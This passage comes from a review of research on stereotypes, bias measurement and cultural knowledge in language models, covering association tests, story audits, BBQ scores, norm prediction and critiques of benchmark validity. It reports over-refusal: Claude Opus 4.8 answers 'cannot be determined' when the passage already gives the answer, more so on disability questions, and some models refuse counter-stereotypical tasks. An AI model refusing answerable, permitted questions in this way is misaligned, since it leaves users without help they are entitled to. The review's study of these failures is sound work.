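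*Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) extended this kind of testing beyond English. Dialect probably still affects the way many models describe people, but the courtroom results can't be assumed to apply to the frontier models of 2026.

### Word associations and forced choices

Psychologists use the Implicit Association Test to find associations that people would not admit to. Participants sort words and faces as fast as they can by pressing one of two keys. Many are faster when White faces share a key with pleasant words than when Black faces do, including people who reject the stereotype.

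Bai and colleagues built a version that needs no reaction times. They gave a model a list of words such as "wedding" and "office" and told it to write one of two names, for example Julia or Ben, after each. They set out the scoring in a preprint, *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024). In this example it amounts to

$$\text{bias} = \frac{\text{home words given to Julia}}{\text{all words given to Julia}} + \frac{\text{work words given to Ben}}{\text{all words given to Ben}} - 1$$

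The score is 1 if every word follows the stereotype, −1 if every word goes against it, and 0 if the names make no difference. In one run, GPT-4 assigned seven of 14 school subjects to "girl" and seven to "boy". Five of the girl's subjects were arts or humanities and five of the boy's were sciences, so the score was 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or 0.43. When it had to write "white" or "black" after each of 16 words, it wrote "white" after all eight pleasant words and "black" after all eight unpleasant ones, so the score was 1.

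The researchers tested eight models from 2024 or earlier on 21 stereotypes and found bias on average in 19. The larger models tended to score higher for bias. The models never refused this task, although they refused about a fifth of the decision tasks described below.

A high score shows that a model has learned an association, which is unsurprising. According to *Implicit Bias Reflects the Company That Words Keep*, words for women appear near family words more often than words for men do in ordinary text, and even in children's books. A model that must choose between Julia and Ben for "wedding" can rely only on such associations. Bai and colleagues do not necessarily want a model that scores 0, since it might be unable to recognize a stereotype.

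Their decision test is therefore more important. In one task, GPT-4 wrote profiles of Julia and Ben, a married couple, and then suggested which should lead a workshop on weddings and which a workshop on management. It tended to give Ben the management workshop. On average, the eight models' decisions disadvantaged marginalized groups, though the bias was weaker than in the word pairings.

The two tests sometimes gave different results. The word test showed no bias against Asian or Hispanic names, yet GPT-4 steered applicants with those names toward lower-status jobs. In a further analysis of GPT-4, the odds of a discriminatory decision were about 2.7 times as high for a word score of 1 as for a score of 0. However, GPT-4 did both tasks in the same prompt, so its word list could have influenced the decision that followed.

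GPT-4's answers were also much fairer when it was asked about one person at a time. When asked whether female students should study science, it answered yes about 91% of the time. Forcing a choice can exaggerate the size of the bias, because even a faint leaning then becomes visible. But employers also have to choose when two people apply for one job, and a faint leaning that settled thousands of close decisions the same way would do real harm.

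Later work suggests that the pattern persists beyond these eight models. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* repeated both tests with medical material on ten models, including ChatGPT-4o. About 66% of the decisions gave the marginalized patient the unfavorable option, compared with 50% in an even split. Reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, did not significantly reduce the bias. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) repeated the word test with and without reasoning and found that reasoning reduced the bias in some cases but not all.

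### What a count of reasoning tokens can show

Unlike the human test, which measures effort, the word test records only answers. In *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models*, Lee and Lai (2025) tried to get closer to the human test by counting the tokens, or fragments of text, that a model produces while reasoning. They treated a higher count like a slower reaction.

Each prompt listed the names and words for a test and gave the model a rule for pairing them. One rule paired men with career and women with family, and the other reversed the pairs. The model then had to apply the rule to a single name, such as Steve. The rule always determined the correct answer, so the model did not need to rely on stereotypes. Six of the ten tests were about race or gender. Two others, which did not involve social groups, compared flowers with insects and musical instruments with weapons.

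In most of the tests, o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen-3 8B used more tokens when the rule went against the usual association. The average increase for o3-mini was 53%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet used fewer tokens when the rule went against the association in seven tests, including all six on race and gender.

The token count can show a difference that answers alone would not, because a model can place every name correctly under both rules and still need more text to follow one of them. But the count cannot show why. The extra text might be a check that the rule is not a mistake, a remark about stereotypes, or a sign that the pairing is unusual. All five models also used more tokens when insects went with pleasant words, which nobody would call prejudice. The gender results may likewise reflect how familiar the pairings are, which matters to users only if it changes an answer or how the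 model treats someone. OpenAI does not release o3-mini's reasoning, so outsiders cannot check what its extra tokens contained.

Claude's reversal is even harder to interpret. Bias came up far more often in its reasoning than in that of the other models, and the task was often identified there as an Implicit Association Test. Recognition of the test does not easily explain why Claude wrote more under the stereotypical rule on race and gender, because the test's name appeared almost three times as often under the counter-stereotypical rule. Lee and Lai suggest that safety training played a part but leave the mechanism open.

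Lee and Lai excluded refusals from the main counts, but these may be more informative, since a user would notice them. Nearly all came in the race tests. Claude refused 21% of all prompts, and 84% of its refusals were under the stereotypical rule. o3-mini refused only 6%, but 85% of its refusals were under the rule that paired African Americans with pleasant words and European Americans with unpleasant ones. Lee and Lai worry that this kind of safety training protects stereotypes by blocking their opposites. o3-mini may instead have refused because the rule insulted White people, but it refused the equivalent insult to Black people far less often.

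### Stereotypes across 650,000 stories

People rarely ask a chatbot to sort names into categories, but they do ask for stories. In *StereoTales*, Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) looked for distributional harm, which appears only across many answers. Most of them work at Giskard, which LeMagIT's *Tous les grands modèles d’IA véhiculent des stéréotypes « préjudiciables » (étude)* (2026) describes as an AI security specialist. Giskard may benefit from finding faults in models, but it has released the data and code for others to check.

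Each prompt specified one fact about the main character, such as being Jewish or having a low income, and a situation, such as going to a job interview. Combining 79 facts with 36 situations gave 2,844 prompts, which native speakers translated, covering ten languages in all. Each of 23 recent models wrote one story of about 200 words for every prompt in each language, producing roughly 650,000 stories. Three language models then read each story and recorded the character's other traits, such as age, religion and profession.

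To find out which traits went together, the researchers calculated the lift:

$$\text{Lift}(a,b) = \frac{P(b \mid a)}{P(b)}$$

Here $a$ is the fact in the prompt and $b$ is a trait the model added. As a hypothetical example, if 8% of all a model's characters worked in finance but 24% of its Jewish characters did, the lift would be 24/8, or 3. If 12% of the Jewish characters worked in finance, the lift would be 1.5. The researchers kept associations that had a lift of at least 2 and were statistically significant.

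The formula compares a model's output for one group of characters with its output overall, not with the real world. If 80% of a model's characters and 95% of its engineers were men, the lift would be only about 1.2. A trait that more than half of the characters share can never reach a lift of 2, while a rare trait can easily reach it by going from 1% to 2%.

This procedure produced 1,580 different associations. To decide which were harmful, Le Jeune and colleagues recruited 247 people in the United Kingdom, and about eight of them rated each association. They counted an association as harmful if its median rating was at least 4 out of 5.

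All 23 models produced harmful associations, from 20 for MiniMax M2.5 to 45 for Gemini 3 Flash, along with about 200 benign ones. Every model linked non-binary characters with the arts, and 12 linked Jewish characters with finance. A quarter of the harmful associations appeared in at least half of the models, which suggests a common source, such as similar training text.

More capable models did not produce fewer harmful associations. Model size made no detectable difference, and models that users ranked higher in head-to-head comparisons produced slightly more. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral tended to produce fewer harmful associations than those from Google and Alibaba, but the difference was not statistically conclusive.

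Telling models not to use stereotypes reduced the number of harmful associations, but asking for diverse and inclusive characters worked no better than giving no such instruction.

The models also rated how harmful the associations were, and their ratings correlated with the human ratings at 0.62. They had therefore produced many associations that they would rate as harmful if asked. This is some of the best evidence for the view that models have learned to recognize stereotypes without learning to avoid them. The models underrated harm linked to income, education, age and religion, and slightly overrated harm linked to gender, a traditional focus of fairness research.

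The study does not show what post-training did, because it did not compare models before and after. There is also no obvious standard for judging a count of 20 or 45 harmful associations. Human authors who wrote 28,440 very short stories from the same prompts would surely use stereotypes too, perhaps more often.

### Different languages, different stereotypes

Testing a model only in English would miss many of these associations. For a typical model, about half of the harmful ones appeared in only one or two of the ten languages. In English, models tended to portray Latin American immigrants as less educated. Models linked rural characters with illiteracy almost exclusively in languages associated with developing countries. French, Italian and Dutch shared many harmful associations. Dutch is not a Romance language, so shared culture seems a better explanation than shared grammar. A few associations,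 such as the one between women and administrative jobs, appeared in all ten languages.

Le Jeune and colleagues also found that models generally produced more harmful associations about a minority when prompted in a language whose speakers include that minority. One exception was that harmful associations about Christians were more common in the languages of mostly Christian countries. The researchers suggest that "Christian" in an English story often brings up a working-class Latin American immigrant and the stereotypes about such immigrants. A table of pairs cannot confirm this because it cannot separate religion from class.

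All the harm ratings came from British raters, 89.9% of whom were White. Le Jeune and colleagues chose a uniform group because raters from different cultures would often disagree, making their ratings hard to combine. They argue that the counts are lower bounds, since British raters would overlook some insults that are obvious in Hindi or Arabic. But British raters may also have objected to associations that people in India or Ukraine consider harmless, so the true counts for those countries' languages could be higher or lower. A new group of raters could settle this using the existing stories.

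*From Language to Country to Valence* (Sun, 2026) partly supports testing in several languages. The audit used 12,000 Reddit posts in English, Spanish, French or German. Six older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, filled blanks in the posts by choosing between a stereotypical and a counter-stereotypical option, ten times for each post. The score was 0 if a model split its choices evenly and 1 if it made the same choice every time. Every model scored lowest in English, where the average was 0.25, compared with about 0.32 in Spanish and German.

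However, a model that chose the counter-stereotypical option all ten times would also score 1, so the audit measured how one-sided the choices were, not whether they were prejudiced. Ten coin flips would score about 0.25 on average, and the three commercial models scored around that level or lower in every language. The audit therefore shows that results in English may not carry over to other languages, but it does not confirm that the models favor harmful stereotypes in those languages.

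A test that gives one score for English or one for Spanish would hide differences within that language. Posts from Australian forums scored an average of 0.28, compared with 0.22 for Canadian ones, although both sets were in English. The posts covered different topics, so the cause may not be national culture.

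## The view that better models and training are closing the gaps

People who hold this view regard misread customs and stereotyped answers as ordinary defects that developers can fix with better data, more training or clearer prompts. They can cite a benchmark on which stereotyped guesses have almost disappeared, and studies in which models predict a society's norms or values well. Their case is stronger for failures that developers already test for than for knowledge of how cultures differ and change.

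### BBQ and its two bias scores

The Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ), which Parrish and colleagues introduced in 2021, presents each question in two forms. An invented item in its style might read: "A 78-year-old and a 22-year-old were trying to book a taxi with a phone app. Who had trouble with the app?" The model can choose the older person, the younger person or "cannot be determined", which is the correct answer in this ambiguous form. The clarified form adds a sentence that gives the answer, for example that the 22-year-old kept asking for help. The correct answer fits the stereotype in about half of the clarified questions.

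Each form has its own bias score. For clarified questions it is

$$s_{\text{clarified}} = 2 \times \frac{\text{answers that fit the stereotype}}{\text{answers that name a person}} - 1$$

and for ambiguous questions the same quantity is multiplied by the error rate:

$$s_{\text{ambiguous}} = (1 - \text{accuracy}) \times \left(2 \times \frac{\text{answers that fit the stereotype}}{\text{answers that name a person}} - 1\right)$$

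Both scores run from −1 to 1, and 0 means no lean toward or against the stereotype. Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 ambiguous questions right and names a person in the other 100, and 70 of those guesses fit the stereotype. The lean among those guesses is 2 × 0.7 − 1, or 0.4. Multiplying that by the 10% error rate gives a score of 0.04, or 4%. Suppose the model also names a person in 900 of 1,000 clarified questions, and 480 of those answers fit the stereotype. Its score on these questions is 2 × 480/900 − 1, or about 6.7%.

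Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, a model released in May 2026, reports 99.9% accuracy on ambiguous questions and a bias score of 0.07%. Claude Mythos Preview reached 100% accuracy. These results leave almost no room for improvement, and Anthropic describes its later models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, as generally similar to their predecessors on bias.

However, a near-zero score on ambiguous questions mostly reflects how rarely a model guesses, because the formula multiplies any lean toward or against stereotypes by the error rate. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an accuracy of 97.5% and a bias score of 1.41%. If Anthropic used the standard formula, the lean among the wrong answers was 1.41/2.5, or about 0.56, so roughly 78% of them fit the stereotype. The rarity of these guesses matters more to someone reading the model's answers, but their skew is more relevant to whether the associations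 are gone.

Opus 4.8 answered only 72.1% of the clarified questions correctly, compared with 81.3% for Opus 4.7 and 88.1% for Sonnet 4.6. About 97% of its errors were "cannot be determined", even though the passage contained the answer, so it named the wrong person in fewer than 1% of cases. Anthropic calls this over-refusal, not bias. That seems a fair description of the scores, but the decline from Opus 4.7 was largest for questions about disability and nationality. A user asking about a disabled applicant could get a less useful answer than one asking about somebody else, which comes close to what Rauh and colleagues call a failure of capability fairness. Anthropic ran the test without extended reasoning or its usual system prompt, so the model may do better in ordinary use.

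### Do users' names change the answers?

BBQ's questions are about strangers in short passages. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, a 2024 OpenAI study, is closer to daily use. It examined whether ChatGPT answers people differently because of their names. The study compared answers to the same requests under names that suggest different genders or races, and used a language model to look for stereotypes in the differences. It found no difference in overall quality, and fewer than 1% of the differences linked to names reflected a harmful stereotype.

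This evidence about 2024 models is reassuring because it came from realistic requests rather than forced choices. But the company was studying its own product and used its own model for most of the grading. A name is also only one clue to a person's identity, and Hofmann and colleagues found that models could respond favorably to a group's name and unfavorably to its dialect.

### Everyday norms in the United States

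The favorable evidence on everyday norms comes from the same research group that found models so poor at comparing 90 societies. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, 555 Americans rated how appropriate it is to do things such as cry on a bus, on a scale from 0 to 9. About 40 of them rated each of the 555 scenarios. The researchers then asked four models to estimate the average ratings.

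GPT-4.5's estimates were off by 0.68 points on average, closer than any of the 555 participants' own ratings. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 were off by 0.76, 0.81 and 0.87, and each beat at least 98% of the participants. When the researchers rounded the models' estimates to whole numbers, like the participants' ratings, the models still beat at least 96%.

The comparison favors the models because they had to guess an average, while the participants gave their own opinions. A participant who has no objection to crying on a bus may differ from the average but has not made a mistake. *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms* avoids this problem by comparing six models with 320 people who also estimated the averages. The models were clearly more accurate than the average person. People often gave extreme answers, as if a behavior were simply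 right or wrong, even when asked to estimate what a population thinks.

A group of people is much harder to beat than one person. People make different mistakes, so averaging their estimates cancels many of them. Models tend to make the same ones. In the earlier study, the errors of any two models correlated at between 0.29 and 0.60, or 0.49 on average. If $n$ equally accurate forecasters have errors that correlate at $\rho$, averaging their forecasts leaves this share of the error variance:

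$$\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}$$

The share is 0.62 for four models with $\rho = 0.49$, whereas it would be 0.25 for four forecasters with unrelated errors. Asking several chatbots is therefore a poor substitute for asking several people. Combining models with people worked best.

Some of the shared errors suggest what the models were missing. Three of the four models rated reading in church as much less appropriate than the American participants did, probably because the participants were thinking of hymns and scripture. All four underrated how appropriate it is to mumble at the movies, although speaking quietly is the considerate way to talk there.

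These results are good evidence that a model can learn unwritten rules from text alone, at least for a country that produces a lot of text. They are weaker evidence of steady progress. GPT-5 correlated slightly better with the American averages than GPT-4.5 did, but all three later models were further from those averages in absolute terms.

### Forty countries on a map of values

Models can also do well across countries when the subject is broad values. Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, tested Gemini 3.6 Flash, Qwen3.6-Plus, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 against the World Values Survey. They named a country and asked each model what share of people there would choose each answer to ten of the survey's questions. They used these estimates to place the country on the Inglehart–Welzel map. One axis runs from traditional to secular values, including views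 on religion and obedience. The other runs from concern with economic and physical security to emphasis on tolerance, participation and self-expression.

Placing every country at the center of the map would give an average error of 0.40 units. The models' average errors ranged from 0.15 for Gemini to 0.24 for Qwen. The models also mostly kept countries about as far apart as the survey did, although Claude's spread on the traditional–secular axis was 65% of the survey's.

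Models may do so much better here than on everyday norms because researchers have been publishing this survey's results, and versions of this map, for decades. A model's training text probably contains many descriptions of how religious or secular a country is, but few of how people there feel about reading a newspaper at a party. Plentiful text does not guarantee accuracy, though. Four of the five countries or territories with the largest errors were Thailand, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, and most of these have languages with plenty of text online.

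The models were much worse at describing change. Researchers had surveyed each of the 40 countries three or four times between about 1999 and 2023, so Daryani and colleagues repeated their questions with the year of each survey added. In the ten countries that had moved in a clear direction, each model reproduced between 45% and 68% of the movement. Six other countries had reversed course. The model's answers turned sharply at the right time and covered at least half of the real distance in only four of the 24 combinations of these countries and models.

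Nearly all the countries drifted toward secular and self-expression values, so a model that moved every country that way would usually get the direction right, even if it had no information about when each one changed. The researchers checked for this by shuffling each model's steps between periods, for example comparing its step for 2005–2012 with the actual change in 2012–2017. If a model's steps reflected when a country had changed, they should match the survey worse after shuffling. Gemini's match worsened in every version of the check and Qwen's in none, while the results for Claude and GPT depended on which countries were included.

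When the prompt gave no year, the models' answers best matched, on average, a survey 4.5 to 7 years older than the latest one. Naming the year of the latest survey made almost no difference. Newer training data might shorten this lag, but a model that is accurate only about the present will become wrong as soon as a country changes.

Daryani and colleagues acknowledge that two axes leave out much of culture, including norms and practices, and that the surveys miss what happened between one survey and the next. They also note that the models may contain historical knowledge that simply mentioning a year does not bring out.

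### Local knowledge hidden by weak language skills

If a model does worse in Telugu than in English on questions about Telugu speakers' culture, it may lack the knowledge in Telugu, or it may just be bad at Telugu. In *The Masked Advantage*, Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these explanations for about 80 models and 13 languages.

They asked two sets of multiple-choice questions in both English and the local language. The general questions needed no local knowledge, so any difference in scores between languages should reflect language skill. The cultural questions came from regional benchmarks, and native speakers confirmed that they were about the local culture. Scores on these should depend on both language skill and access to cultural knowledge.

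Percentages from the two sets cannot be compared directly because one set may be harder. The researchers therefore used a Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing, which estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker on one scale:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - b)}}$$

Here $b$ is the difficulty of a question, which they assumed to be the same in both languages, and $\theta$ is a model's ability on one set of questions in one language. The measure of access to cultural knowledge is then a difference between two differences:

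$$\text{knowledge gap} = (\theta_{\text{cultural, local}} - \theta_{\text{cultural, English}}) - (\theta_{\text{general, local}} - \theta_{\text{general, English}})$$

A positive result means switching to the local language lowers performance less, or raises it more, on cultural questions than on general ones. The averages below are grouped by how much digital material exists in each language.

| Languages | Local minus English, general questions | Local minus English, cultural questions | Knowledge gap |
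|---|---|---|---|
| Telugu, Nepali | −1.22 | −0.27 | 0.95 |
| Bengali, Greek | −0.95 | −0.26 | 0.70 |
| Hindi, Persian, Korean, Polish, Dutch | −0.76 | −0.07 | 0.68 |
| Arabic, Japanese, Chinese, French | −0.54 | +0.22 | 0.77 |

The first row means that if a model answers both general and cultural questions correctly half of the time in English, it would get about 23% of the general ones and about 43% of the cultural ones right in Telugu or Nepali. Accuracy falls on both in the local language, but much less where local knowledge matters. An ordinary accuracy score does not show this advantage.

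The knowledge gap was positive in 98% of the combinations of model and language that Zhang and colleagues highlight. Four commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, had smaller language handicaps and mostly did better outright on cultural questions in the local language. These results are encouraging for the view that ordinary progress will help, because if a model already has the knowledge, developers can uncover it by improving the model's command of the language, without collecting new facts about the culture.

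But the method depends on translation being equally harmless to both sets of questions, and the translations ran in opposite directions. The general questions came from a benchmark first written in English, while the cultural ones were written in the local language and Claude Sonnet 4 translated them into English. Translation errors would therefore lower the local-language score on the general questions and the English score on the cultural ones, and both effects would make the knowledge gap look larger. The gap would also look larger if a model had seen the original version of a question in training. Native speakers rejected poor translations of the cultural questions, which reduces the problem, but some of the advantage could still come from this design.

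Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some languages had few cultural questions and that they tested only multiple choice. The second limit is serious because models in the Igbo study often picked the right option but could not explain it.

### Naming the culture and adapting the model

The simplest remedy is to name the culture in the prompt. When Daryani and colleagues named no country, the models' answers were 0.49 to 0.62 units from the countries' real positions, which is worse than placing every country at the center of the map. Naming the country removed about two-thirds of this error. But a country's name can only bring out what a model has already learned about it. Eriksson and colleagues named the society in every question of their main test, and the models' answers still barely reflected which societies were stricter.

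A more expensive remedy is to build or adapt a model for a region. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, models from China gained 1.07 on Chinese cultural questions when tested in Chinese rather than English, compared with 0.28 for other models. Models from the United Arab Emirates gained 0.82 in Arabic, while other models lost 0.12. French models gained 0.70 in French, compared with 0.38 for other models. These figures are changes from each model's own score in English, so they don't show that a regional model would answer more questions correctly than a strong general one.

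The researchers also tested five models that developers had adapted to Greek, Polish, Persian or Arabic by training them further on material in that language. All five did better on cultural questions in that language than in English, unlike the average general-purpose model. But the knowledge gap was larger for the two Greek models and the Polish one than for general-purpose models, and slightly smaller for the Persian and Arabic ones. Extra training seems to improve a model's command of a language quite reliably, but five models are too few to say when it also adds knowledge of the culture.

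### Instructions and word-by-word steering

Instructions can also reduce stereotypes, although in StereoTales only some wordings worked.

Raheem (2026), in *Decoding-Time Debiasing via Process Reward Models*, went further by intervening while the models were generating text. GPT-4o-mini, acting as an automated judge, scored words from 0 to 1 for fairness and fluency. Raheem compared three methods. In the simplest, the model proposes several words and the judge picks the best. In the second, the model checks its word against eight written rules, such as not treating disability as incompetence, and revises the word if it breaks one. In the third, the judge explains what is wrong with a word and the model tries again.

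The methods differed a great deal when models filled a single blank in 100 English sentences:

| Method | Fairness, GPT-4o-mini | Fairness, Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Judge picks the best of several words | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Model checks its word against rules | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| Judge criticizes, model revises | 0.92 | 0.92 |

Written rules helped the stronger model but barely changed the small one, which apparently could not apply them to its own words. Picking the best of several words did little because small models tended to propose nearly the same word each time. Criticism worked for all four models tested, in both Urdu and English, and usually also made the sentences more fluent.

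The gains were smaller in open-ended generation, where the models wrote 20 words for each of ten prompts. GPT-4o-mini's fairness score rose from 0.46 to about 0.65 with criticism or self-checking. The small models' writing often became incoherent under word-by-word correction. Criticism also required about 2.2 model calls per word instead of one. Gender stereotypes were the easiest to remove, while those about disability and religion often remained.

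These scores are circular because the same judge criticized the words and graded the results. The method also kept a revision only if that judge gave it a higher combined score for fairness and fluency, so some improvement was almost guaranteed. Raheem acknowledges that no people rated the results, that the samples were small, and that a model's text may come to look fair while its underlying associations stay the same.

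In one prompt, nurses turn to a new lead surgeon. GPT-4o-mini continued with "him", which the judge scored 0.30 for fairness. After criticism, it wrote "her" and scored 1.00. But a single story cannot show this kind of bias, which lies in how often the model chooses each gender across many stories. If the method changed "him" to "her" every time, every surgeon would be a woman, and a judge that looked at one story at a time would give every story full marks.

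## The view that current tests do not measure culture or bias well

Critics of current tests think that both the alarming and the reassuring results deserve less confidence than they get, because the tests may lack construct validity. If a test measures something other than the concept in its name, its scores do not show whether a model understands a culture or is fair. Strong evidence shows that many scores are hard to interpret, but little of it suggests that the underlying failures are not real.

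### From a concept to a score

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, compare evaluating AI systems to measuring democracy or ideology. Nobody can observe these directly, and people disagree about what the words mean. The researchers therefore adapt a 2001 framework by the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier. Its four steps are defining the concept, building an instrument, applying it, and checking the results, which often means revising an earlier step.

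Suppose a developer wants to know how often a chatbot gives Iranian users a "culturally appropriate reply". The phrase could mean following local etiquette, avoiding stereotypes, or respecting what a particular user wants. The developer has to choose an explicit definition and observable signs of it. The definition might be a reply that most adults in Iran would not find rude, and one sign might be declining a first offer, as is customary in the etiquette called taarof. A mistake in either means measuring the wrong thing. This definition, for example, ignores users who find taarof tiresome and want a direct answer.

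The instrument is everything that produces a score, including the scenes, the instructions to graders and the rule for adding up points. Even when a concept is well defined, the instrument can fail to measure it as defined. If a rubric gives one point for declining the tea and one for each warm phrase, a gushing reply that accepts the tea at once could get the top score.

The developer applies the instrument to a sample of replies, which can mislead if it doesn't represent the kind of use being judged. Replies from typical use, for example, differ from replies to users who are trying to make the system misbehave. A developer who tests only scenes about tea and taxis also learns little about how the system handles emails to landlords.

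Finally, the developer checks whether the scores roughly agree with other good measures of the same concept and differ from measures of other concepts. A general politeness score would fail this check as a measure of taarof, because a reply can be polite by ordinary standards and still break the custom. The usual error here is to skip a check. For example, a developer who compares scores only with an answer key cannot detect a mistake in the definition behind the key.

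According to Wallach and colleagues, machine learning researchers often go straight from a loosely defined concept to a test, without first writing down what the concept means. This makes it harder for people outside the field to take part, because an anthropologist or an Iranian patient can argue with a written definition but would struggle to find the same decision in the code of a scoring program.

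### Norwegian salmon and other stereotypes

This line of criticism goes back to *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues, 2021), which audited four stereotype benchmarks. Two of them, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, measure whether a model assigns a higher probability to a stereotypical sentence than to a contrasting one. The other two, WinoBias and Winogender, test whether a model links pronouns such as "she" to the right person in sentences about occupations.

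The audit's title comes from a StereoSet item labeled as being about race. The item begins "I really like Norweigan salmon" (misspelled in the original). The model then chooses between an exchange student who starred in art shows and plays and one who starred on the football team. Neither answer clearly reveals a racial stereotype.

Four of the researchers checked a random sample of 100 tests from each benchmark, or all 120 templates in the case of Winogender. The share of tests without any problem ranged from 0% in the part of StereoSet that contains the salmon test to 58% in Winogender, and was 3% in CrowS-Pairs. Ignoring easily repaired problems, such as typos and mismatched grammar, would have raised the share to only 9% in that part of StereoSet and 7% in CrowS-Pairs.

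Many of the other problems arise because the tests lack a settled definition of a stereotype. One pair contrasts a caring mother with a mean one, but a preference for "caring" is hardly harmful. The pair cannot detect the more harmful belief that mothers are more caring than fathers, because it never mentions fathers. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs also treat an even split between stereotypical and contrasting sentences as ideal, so a model that chose at random would get a perfect score.

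These percentages are rough because the researchers both devised and applied the categories, and they rejected any test with even one flaw. A more lenient reader would keep more of the items, but would probably still reject the one about salmon.

### Six flaws in cultural benchmarks

AlKhamissi and colleagues examined cultural benchmarks in a similar way, using ideas from anthropology. They selected 20 benchmarks by hand, although their list of results has 21 entries, and found six recurring flaws.

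| Flaw | Example or explanation | Benchmarks affected, out of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Relying on skewed platforms | Material from Reddit, X or Wikipedia stands in for everyone | 20 |
| Treating a few annotators as representatives | Their answers become the norms of a whole group | 16 |
| Reducing morality to survey answers | A judgment that depends on the situation becomes a rating or a yes | 7 |
| Treating countries as cultures | A benchmark assigns one set of norms to everyone in China | 6 |
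| Assuming agreement | The majority's answer counts as correct and other answers as noise | 6 |
| Removing context | A question leaves out the history or relationships that give an act its meaning | 4 |

The counts are weak evidence about cultural benchmarks in general, because the researchers were looking for recurring patterns and did not try to choose a representative sample. Some of their classifications are also debatable. For example, they do not list NormAd among the benchmarks that treat countries as cultures, although it tests etiquette country by country. According to Bagheri Nezhad's summary, Wu and colleagues surveyed 105 benchmarks and found that they concentrate on majority populations, dominant languages and national categories. This gives broader support to the complaint that benchmarks treat countries as cultures.

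Treating countries or languages as cultures can make a model look better than it is. The LLM-GLOBE benchmark, for example, equates Arabic with "Middle Eastern culture". A model that cannot distinguish Algerian norms from Saudi ones would lose no points on a test that does not separate them. AlKhamissi and colleagues would still keep nationality as one layer among several, which seems sensible because emergency numbers and drinking ages depend on the country.

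Relying on a few annotators can distort results in either direction. If the only Iranian annotator dislikes taarof, a model that follows the custom will lose points for it.

### Why culture is not trivia

In *Culture is Not Trivia*, Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman (2025) argue that these flaws recur because researchers lack a theory of culture. They reviewed the limitations reported in 57 papers from 2022 to 2024. The most common, reported in 40% of the papers, was that the work covered only a few cultures. In 28%, researchers acknowledged that their categories were too coarse to show differences within a group, and in 12% that their data could not keep up with cultural change. So researchers generally know about these problems but keep producing similar tests.

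Zhou and colleagues' most original argument is that projects that collect cultural facts from the web mainly collect stereotypes. Many people in the American Midwest call fizzy drinks "pop" where other Americans say "soda". If a stranger says "pop", that is evidence of where they grew up. But the statement "Midwesterners say pop" is part of the region's reputation, and people can repeat it or joke about it without ever having been there. A program that searches the web for statements about what some group believes or does will mostly find reputations.

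Stereotypes can be accurate, so many answers in a quiz based on them may be correct. But a model could pass such a quiz by knowing only what people say about a country.

A quiz also removes the situation that gives a word its meaning. "Bird" probably suggests a robin or a sparrow to someone taking a test, but a turkey to an American at Thanksgiving dinner. Zhou and colleagues suggest that many projects should aim for localization, which means making a system work for particular users in a particular setting. That goal is more manageable, but it would mean giving up a single score for general cultural competence.

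### How the wording and format change the answer

A test can also be unreliable, meaning that its results change when nothing relevant has changed. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 opinion questions that people in 15 countries had already answered. They varied whether the options ran from "very important" downward or from "not at all important" upward, and whether the model had to give an option's number or its text, neither of which should matter.

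With all answers put on a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation between countries was 0.114, about a third of the distance between neighboring options on a four-point question. The changes in format often had a larger effect than this difference between countries. Two studies of the same model could therefore find that it resembles different countries just because one listed the options in reverse.

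The models' choices were also unstable, apparently much more for some kinds of preference than for others. GPT-4o rewrote cover letters to express opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism, and the five models rated them. Asking for an explanation before the rating had a very large effect on preferences about long-term versus short-term thinking (0.77), but almost none on preferences about hierarchy (0.015).

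Khan and colleagues also found that grouping countries by one or two cultural dimensions did not reliably produce the same groups as using all six. This was true of both the human data and the models' answers, so a test of individualism alone cannot show whether a model fits a culture in general.

When the researchers asked the models to answer as people from a given country, the models' answers were 6.14 times as far from the human answers as the countries' answers were from each other. Optimizing the prompt with real survey answers reduced this ratio to 1.94. However, national averages differ less than individual answers do, so a single Brazilian respondent would probably also look unusual by this measure. Survey researchers have long known that the design of a scale affects people's answers. Khan and colleagues did not measure how much people's answers would shift under the same changes,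 so their study does not show that models are less consistent than people.

Khan and colleagues' last experiment revisits a finding by Mazeika and colleagues that GPT-4o appeared to value lives in some countries more than in others. The original study forced the model to choose between two outcomes. Khan and colleagues also got a ranking of countries when they used a four-point scale with no neutral option, but once they added a neutral midpoint, GPT-4o chose it every time and the ranking disappeared. They take this as a sign that the ranking came from the test's design.

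### Asking about one group or comparing two

A neutral option might also hide a preference that would matter if the model had to choose. Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, tested this by presenting the same benchmark items in different ways. In one version they asked about a single group, for example whether a school should hire Mary as a math teacher. In the other, the model had to choose between Mary and James. They measured bias with a parity gap:

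$$\text{parity gap} = \text{average of } \left[P(\text{favors option } +) - P(\text{favors option } -)\right]$$

Here + is one of the two groups or the stereotypical answer, and − is its counterpart. The gap is 0 if a model treats both alike, for example if it recommends hiring Mary 90% of the time and James 90% of the time. If the same model picks James over Mary in 65% of direct comparisons, the gap in those comparisons is 0.65 − 0.35, or 0.30. Both results are possible because a model can recommend the two candidates equally often and still tend to favor one when it must choose between them.

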